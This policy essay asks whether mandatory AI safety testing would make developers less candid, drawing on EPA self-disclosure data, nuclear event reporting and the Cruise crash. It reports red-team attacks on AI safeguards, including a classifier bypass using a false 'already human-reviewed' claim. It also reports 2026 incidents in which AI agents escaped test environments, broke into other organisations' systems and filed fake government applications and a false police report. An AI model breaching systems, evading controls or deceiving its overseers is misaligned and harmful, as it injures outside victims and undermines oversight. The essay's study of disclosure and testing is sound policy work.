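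More than half of the violations companies disclosed were failures to notify authorities about hazardous chemicals under one section of one law, which rarely came up in the EPA's ordinary cases. The EPA's most common finding in administrative cases was the unauthorised discharge of pollutants into water, which companies almost never disclosed.

A missing report can be serious, since firefighters need to know which chemicals are in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared fines, using the amounts before any reduction for self-disclosure. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, against $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases. About half of the ordinary case records listed no fine, but counting these as zero didn't change the conclusion.

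One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 600 of the disclosed violations. In 511 of them, it had failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and in the other 89 it lacked plans for dealing with diesel fuel spills.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the fines explains part of the pattern. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company reports itself only if that costs less than the fine it can expect for staying silent. Under the Audit Policy, a company that discloses pays back its gains but not the gravity component of the fine. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when the gravity component's share of the full fine is greater than the chance that the EPA would miss the violation, regardless of the fine's size.

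If the chance of detection is 10%, for example, a company gains from disclosing only if the gravity component is more than 90% of the fine. GTE's was 98%, because it had saved only $52,264 by not filing its paperwork, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million. A factory that has saved millions by not treating its waste would have to pay those millions back if it disclosed, so it gains from disclosing only if the EPA is likely to catch it.

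Private lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing serious violations. People harmed by a factory's emissions can use its confession against it, whereas admitting to a late form is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. The EPA can waive its own penalties but not other people's claims. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some firms may confess to minor violations to distract inspectors from major ones, though they have no direct evidence of this.

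The policy's conditions probably also explain some of the gap between 91.5% and 17%. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and those discovered through required monitoring, and both exclusions remove emissions cases. The gap therefore reflects more than reluctance to admit serious violations, but it does show that the EPA would have learned little about major pollution if it had relied on the Audit Policy instead of its inspectors.

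In August 2008 the EPA announced two initiatives to reverse a fall in disclosures and attract reports of violations that harmed health or the environment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Even in 2005, when the number of companies reporting themselves peaked, about 1,500 facilities disclosed violations, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000.

Disclosing minor violations can still lead companies to behave better. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes) studied industries in different states from 1989 to 2003 and found that audit privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution. But in a sample of 178 chemical facilities, those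 that used the Audit Policy later had similar emissions to those that didn't, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions.

### If the volunteered information became compulsory

The NRC has never had to demand the event reports that INPO sends it, and the EPA's Audit Policy excludes violations found through required monitoring. So neither agency's experience shows what happens when a government requires firms to provide information they used to volunteer.

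If the NRC ordered INPO's members to hand over every event report, they would obey, and the number of reports might not fall. But a control-room operator might tell INPO's analysts less about her mistake, and the analysts might write more cautiously. Judge Jackson expected something like this. An outsider would struggle to notice the change because the plant's records would show that a pump had failed, but not everything the operator knew about the cause.

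Pollution law offers some related evidence, since it requires many firms to measure and report their own emissions. Toffel and Short cite two studies that found recently inspected firms complied better with these requirements. Inspectors can check a factory's readings by taking their own samples, but they can't check in the same way whether an engineer chose not to mention something.

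## AI developers under voluntary testing agreements

Like the nuclear operators that belong to INPO, AI developers have volunteered information that no law required. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of about a year's work with AISI and CAISI. Much of that work concerned safeguards against misuse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way to hijack the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and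 pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In the second project, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public;
- "helpful-only" versions of its models;
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse.

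OpenAI also turned off some protections during the tests and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters. AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to get around a model's rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that testers also received unprotected models, the design of the safeguards and live scores from the filters. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. The testers found, for instance, that a text could get past the filters if it was falsely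 described as already reviewed by a human. Another attack worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and they had no reason to mention anything they had kept from the testers.

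Most of what they describe is access rather than candor. It was mainly the government testers who found flaws and reported them to the companies. The clearest exception is an item on Anthropic's list, "documented vulnerabilities", which presumably means weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. Telling testers about those is candor in the full sense, because it helps them break the product.

The companies also risked little by sharing this kind of bad news. A flaw that a company can fix in a day, or over a summer of weekly meetings, doesn't threaten a launch, and reporting it brings free help from experts. Even the purely selfish firm in Kaplow and Shavell's model would report such a flaw. The 2025 projects are therefore good evidence that voluntary agreements can produce deep access and quick repairs, but weak evidence that a developer would volunteer a finding that might cost it months of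 sales.

A statute could require much of what the companies provided, including helpful-only models, prototypes and documents. It would be harder to require the help they gave during testing. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results, and its engineers explained particular problems to the testers as they came up. The claim that mandatory testing would make developers less candid is most plausible for this kind of help, which AISI would probably lose first if a mandate made the engineers less cooperative.

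AISI's other work depends less on goodwill. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. They needed the model and their own skill, but didn't need OpenAI to disclose any weaknesses. However, developers don't tell AISI how they train their top models, so even friendly relations have left a large gap in its knowledge.

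### Access given, delayed and refused

In 2024, three of the four leading developers had reportedly still not given AISI the early access to models it wanted. By December, access had improved enough for AISI and its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 together before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In August 2026, Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, as Sandle reported.

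Access therefore widened greatly in two years without a law. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which fits this trend, but the total doesn't show how early CAISI got the models or whether developers told it anything its own tests would have missed.

Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that campaigners thought Google DeepMind was failing to keep its public commitments because of a novel way of releasing models. The company was still sharing models with the American and British testers. When a developer promises to test a model before release, people can disagree about what counts as a release. A statute would also have to define the term, but a court could then settle the disagreement.

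Hersey's article also supports the suspicion that developers cooperate partly to keep strict British and American rules at bay.

The best example of voluntary access to a dangerous model came in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Its automated tests alone normally take at least a week, so AISI probably had the model before the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had used early access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, to identify risks in advance, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

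Anthropic shared this model with AISI, though it had strong reasons not to if it wanted to hide bad news. But it also announced the danger publicly, and a frightening description of a model's abilities can be good advertising. AISI was checking a risk that Anthropic had chosen to publicise, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would tell AISI about a risk it preferred to keep quiet.

Over the summer, AISI tested the model's successor, Mythos 5, with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with 17 of the actions involving Mythos 5. Investigators found no harm outside the test. Weeks after AISI reported the actions, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first.

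Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations. The US government had asked developers to keep new models from the British, and the evidence points more towards that request as the reason than towards Anthropic punishing AISI for an embarrassing report, though someone at AISI could reasonably wonder. Anthropic had also responded quite openly to AISI's findings. It admitted that failures in its security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and published its own test, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

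Still, Ticong points out that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations. But the suspicion could make AISI's staff word their next report more gently, whatever Anthropic's motive was.

### When developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers' models entered or misused other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. These incidents give a rough idea of how quickly companies disclose news that could seriously embarrass them. However, the evidence is mostly about what companies told victims and the public, and a company may warn victims quickly but inform testers slowly, or the reverse.

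Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew up a chronology from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents probably were. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public within days.

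So the delay was in OpenAI finding out about the incident, not in reporting it. OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI dated the first unexpected communication between its agents to May, and an outage that they caused in its own systems to early July. Because nobody at OpenAI had understood these signs, a duty to report known incidents would not have brought them to the government's attention, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might have.

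OpenAI then asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review what had happened. It asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July for their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the events in May, which OpenAI disclosed in its own report, but an inspector with legal powers could have chosen which months to examine.

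OpenAI's investigation found other cases of agents leaving their test environments. The press reported this on 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Finds More AI Agents Have Broken Confinement* (2026), and OpenAI gave details of access to other companies' systems in its August report. In September, Collins (2026) accused the company of keeping one such case quiet in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. If that is right, OpenAI chose to delay disclosure, and this is the clearest failure of candor among these incidents.

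In another case, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed in the week of 21 September that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI may have told his government first, in which case it was more open with the government than the announcement suggests.

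On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI had made its own disclosure days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or to publish what it had already found. In the first week of August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

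A later Anthropic case is the best documented from the government's side. One of the company's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In late September, Anthropic detected this and other incidents, including a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, and it had told the authorities by 9 October, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

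| Developer and outside system | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or a government | When the public learned | What came before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | About 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, late July from OpenAI | Hugging Face had already detected the attack |
| OpenAI: other systems, including a German wiki forum | Unclear | By 31 July for some cases | Unclear | 31 July to early September | OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
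| Anthropic: three companies | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement days earlier |
| Meta: another company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | First week of August | OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements |
| OpenAI: Australian government website | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Week of 21 September | Announcement by Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: State Department website | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic's own discovery |

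The delay between an incident and its disclosure includes the time the company takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. Only the second reflects the company's candor. Anthropic took about four months to notice the visa application from May, then about two weeks at most to tell the State Department. OpenAI took a week to identify its agents as the attackers of Hugging Face, then told Hugging Face almost at once. Poor monitoring accounts for most of the delay in both cases.

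In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline drug companies have for reporting side effects. Anthropic would probably have met it for the visa applications, but the disclosure in the German wiki case would probably have come too late. So voluntary disclosure has sometimes, but not reliably, been about as fast as a typical legal deadline would require.

Outside pressure preceded most of the disclosures. Hugging Face had already detected the attack on it, and Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures after a rival had made one. Companies sometimes disclosed an incident only after independent researchers had discovered it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Anthropic's report to the State Department comes closest to an unprompted disclosure, but by then the subject had been in the news for two months and an affected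 agency might have found the applications itself.

Any such list includes only incidents that became public. Companies may have told AISI or CAISI about some of them in confidence weeks earlier, so the dates in the table could make them look less candid with testers than they were. The table could also make companies look too candid, because they may be withholding incidents that nobody else has discovered. Even a Commons committee has had to ask for information; its chair wrote to Narayan on 4 September for an update on matters that included OpenAI's July incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

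The delays also can't show what a mandate would have changed, because no similar group of developers was under one during the same months. The antidepressant and German banking studies could compare firms' behaviour under different rules, but here the same few companies made all the disclosures, and some of them already had reporting duties in Europe and some American states.

### How voluntary the American arrangement is

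American developers could refuse to let CAISI test their models, but the government had other ways to put pressure on them. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was still in court over its disputes with the government when it renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI in May. Anthropic may have valued the testing enough to continue despite the dispute, or it may have wanted to avoid giving the government another grievance, and an observer can't tell which from the signature alone.

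On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a review of the most capable models before release. The order described the review as voluntary and gave the government a 30-day preview of each model, according to The Next Web. Officials completed the detailed framework by its deadline in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the framework covers tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that the government invites developers to take part but does not require them to.

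The White House decided not to publish the framework. Only a select group of companies that might choose to take part would know the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. People briefed on it said it applies to closed models (those the public can't download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The testing standards are classified. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

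Keeping what a company tells the government secret can encourage candor, as in bank supervision. But banks can read the rules that examiners apply, so a manager has some idea of what will happen if she admits a problem. An AI developer that doesn't know the threshold for concern has to guess what will happen. In the worked example earlier, even a small chance of a long delay kept a developer silent, and vague or hidden criteria make that chance harder to rule out.

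A delay was also a real possibility, although no statute gave CAISI the power to hold back a release. Earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate cyber defence. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organisations could use their most powerful cyber models. Constantin (2026), citing CNBC, reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that under Gold Eagle the government had to approve those organisations. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

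If the sources are right, the US government has been able to restrict American developers' sales because of what it learned about a model. The testers at CAISI may not make those decisions, but a developer has to consider where its information might go, so the American experience is a poor example of disclosure without compulsion. Developers may have been less candid than they would be under a purely advisory system, or they may have disclosed more than they wanted because refusing seemed risky.

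The request to keep new models from AISI was another informal instruction. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that it came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 at about the same time. American testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1, or the companies may have understood the request differently.

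By October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). No law changed. Informal pressure interrupted AISI's access to some models for several weeks, and neither AISI nor the developers had a published rule to cite against it.

The administration's attitude to incident reports changed after Anthropic told it about the visa applications. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must report security incidents and repair the damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) called this a mandate. The task force said reporting was a national security duty and not optional, and that it would not tolerate late reports. It named no penalty and no way to check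 compliance, so the demand had less legal force than its wording suggested.

Anthropic had published its own report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved. A State Department official then told the press about the visa applications. Ball and Frazier had warned that developers might come to think that cooperating invites leaks, and a developer's lawyers could cite this disclosure as an example. But it came from the victim, the State Department, rather than from a tester, and victims have good reasons to speak publicly.

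The task force's head, Jay Clayton, demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with the public and everyone affected. The demand was reasonable on its face, but in Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the company that reported itself had just faced visible consequences, while those for staying silent remained vague. A rival deciding how carefully to search its own records for similar incidents could have taken this as a reason to search less carefully. A clear penalty for concealment, or clear leniency for prompt reports, would have corrected that incentive.

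Clayton does not seem to think a mandate would rule out candor. In an interview on 17 October, he cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory reporting and called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

When the American task force met on 12 November, it discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. It also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other critical businesses disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. Those businesses would be reporting mainly as victims, whereas developers would be reporting what their own models had done, so developers have more to fear from being frank. Denmark's aviation law protected the same people it required to report, but the task force was discussing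 a reporting duty for developers and legal protection for the other businesses.

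## AI developers under legal duties, and the bills now proposed

Frontier developers have had to report on their models to at least one government for most of the time since January 2024, first under a federal order and later under European Union and California law. They do not have to send any of these reports to AISI, and CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements. If legal duties make developers more guarded in general, the two institutes should have noticed them becoming less candid.

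### The federal reporting order

Developers had to start complying with President Biden's reporting order in late January 2024, 90 days after he signed it. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and red-team results. They also had to explain how they protected their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model.

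In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed permanent rules. Every quarter, a company would declare whether it was training such a model or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up.

Defenders of the candor claim fear an exchange much like this one, in which developers answer a fixed list of questions and have plenty of time to consult lawyers. But reporting would have carried very little risk for a developer, because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential and the order gave nobody the power to hold up a model's release. The maximum punishment for refusing to answer was a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished its rules, so developers spent about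 a year under a light and confidential duty.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

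All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Journalists can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law, though the office may share them with other parts of government. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

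The law defines an incident narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so California probably didn't require a report of that attack unless the deception clause applied. Most of the disclosures in the summer of 2026 may therefore have been voluntary even for companies covered by SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

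The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, without company names, from 1 January 2027. A low count will be weak evidence of how candid developers are, partly because the definition of an incident excludes so much.

One early dispute shows how a legal duty can make companies more guarded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that can be fined for breaking its published promises has a reason to make the next ones vaguer. This partly supports the claim that mandates produce minimal compliance, although it concerns public documents rather than conversations with testers.

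New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections that most of the others include. SB 53, for example, protects employees who work on catastrophic risk and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

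A 72-hour deadline gives lawyers less time to polish a report, but it also gives engineers less time to work out what happened. Drug companies deal with this by reporting first and investigating afterwards, which works only if regulators don't treat an honest early mistake as a false statement.

Illinois' SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS, which also lists it among the measures that protect whistleblowers. Legislators in California and New York considered such a requirement but removed it, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE now only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. An outside evaluator makes the state less dependent on what a developer chooses to mention, provided the evaluator can see the relevant files.

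### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

A Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

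- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The European list covers more of what happened in 2026 than California's does, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. Lawyers could still dispute whether a particular break-in was serious enough, and whether the duty covers a model not yet released in Europe.

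On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained power to enforce these duties, and it issued binding information requests the same month. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for testing, restrict the model's sale, or recall it.

Article 91 of the Act, which governs information requests, allows a developer's lawyers to answer on its behalf. This is the lawyer-checked disclosure expected under the candor claim. But the developer remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can fine it for either. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a request. A few months of enforcement are too short a record to judge how frank that dialogue can be when either side can turn it into a formal request.

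### Whether voluntary cooperation shrank

If legal duties discouraged voluntary cooperation, we would expect developers to have withdrawn from AISI and CAISI as each duty began, and to have returned when Trump rescinded the federal order.

| When | Legal duties | Voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The federal reporting order is in force | OpenAI and Anthropic sign American agreements in August; the two institutes test OpenAI's o1 together by December |
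| January 2025 | Trump rescinds the order | The agreements continue |
| August–September 2025 | The EU's duties begin | OpenAI and Anthropic describe a year of work with the testers |
| January–May 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | AISI tests Mythos Preview; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign with CAISI |
| August–October 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers | AISI misses pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, then resumes testing new models |

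Cooperation widened while legal duties were in force, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first American agreements under the federal order. The one visible interruption followed a White House request that the companies withhold models from Britain. It came a month after the Commission gained its powers, but testing resumed after the White House changed its position, while the Commission kept those powers. These dates count against the strongest version of the candor claim, that developers under any legal duty stop cooperating voluntarily.

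These laws provide much less evidence about weaker versions of the claim that legal duties make developers less candid. The duties were mild, and CSIS found that the American proposals that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. A company has little reason to resent a law that requires what it already does. Developers also owed the reports to bodies other than AISI, so an engineer could keep talking to AISI without thinking about California's requirements.

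Other changes may have increased cooperation at the same time. Models became more dangerous and the institutes became better at testing them, so developers needed expert help more. The US government also pressured developers in other ways. It blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models and, in June 2026, forced the company to suspend its most advanced ones for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers may have cooperated because they feared similar treatment.

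The Trump administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that confides in CAISI now has to consider whether the White House will also learn what it says. That concern did not arise from a testing mandate, but it could reduce candor more than SB 53 has.

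The most serious limit is that the table records access, not candor. Cooperation could have widened on paper while conversation became more cautious.

### What Cruise left unsaid

A robotaxi crash shows how a technology company may fill in a compulsory safety report when the truth could stop its business. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

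Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update the report after ten days. Both reports described the collision but left out the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired.

At those briefings, Cruise played a video of the crash to federal and state regulators and to the San Francisco mayor's office. Its staff didn't mention the dragging, intending to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also showed journalists a shorter clip that ended before the car moved again.

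California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days later. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $112,500 to another California regulator. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than these penalties did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

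Cruise's reports are a good example of minimal compliance, because they described a crash but omitted the most important fact. The legal duty to report does not explain the omission, since Cruise was just as reticent with journalists, to whom it owed no report. More likely, Cruise was reticent because officials and journalists could both damage a company that needed permission and public trust to put its cars on the road.

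The omission came to light because the car had recorded the crash and regulators talked to each other. Logs of an AI agent's actions could also expose omissions if a law required developers to keep them and let testers read the originals. A tester who relies on a developer's summary may miss what it leaves out, like an official watching a video that freezes.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would give American officials much more power than any of these laws do. The table shows who would examine models under five proposals and how the government could stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the first three. The last two are Anthropic's draft and a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler.

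| Proposal | Who examines the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
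| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge orders a halt at the department's request |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |

Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

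The SAFE AI Act would rely least on developers' goodwill. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners have at the largest banks, and would test models before even internal use. They could observe directly some of what AISI now has to learn from cooperative engineers. Engineers might be more careful around them, though, because the department employing the evaluators would also decide whether to block the model. The aviation evidence suggests that people speak more freely to a body that can't punish them.

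The private evaluators in the other bills could face the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors, who needed the plants to hire them again. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That would bar developers from paying more for a favorable result, but a developer that can choose its evaluator may still prefer a lenient one.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, tries to correct this by threatening the evaluator's licence. The government would have to revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the organisation showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. Evaluators would therefore have a reason to put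 the problems they find in writing, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, as banks do when they report innocent transfers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks Anthropic's draft bill improves on the July FRONTIER Act by keeping evaluators on continuously and giving them better access to information. Bullock still considers the draft weaker overall because it gives the government less power to write rules and stop models. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock's comments alongside much harsher ones.

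The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents. It defines these much as California does, but drops the condition that stolen weights or a loss of control must cause death or injury, so an escaped agent that hurts nobody could count. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, before any harm occurs. This is the closest a statute comes to requiring an early warning, but it would still depend on the developer recognising the risk and admitting that it was catastrophic.

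The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would give developers 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but only if the incident happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

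The exclusion is defensible because tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that has to report everything they uncover may run gentler ones. But a model breaking into someone else's computers during a test is an accident, so a better rule would exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require developers to report anything that goes beyond it.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. The attorneys general could also sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Hiding an incident for six months could bring a penalty of up to about $180 million, compared with the $1.5 million that Cruise paid the road safety agency.

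In Kaplow and Shavell's model, such a large penalty for hiding makes honest reporting more attractive. But an honest incident report might also reveal that a large developer had broken its legal duty to follow its own safety framework. The summary lists no reduced penalty for companies that report themselves, like the one the EPA offers polluters, and no limit on using a report as evidence, like the one pilots have. A developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the report short.

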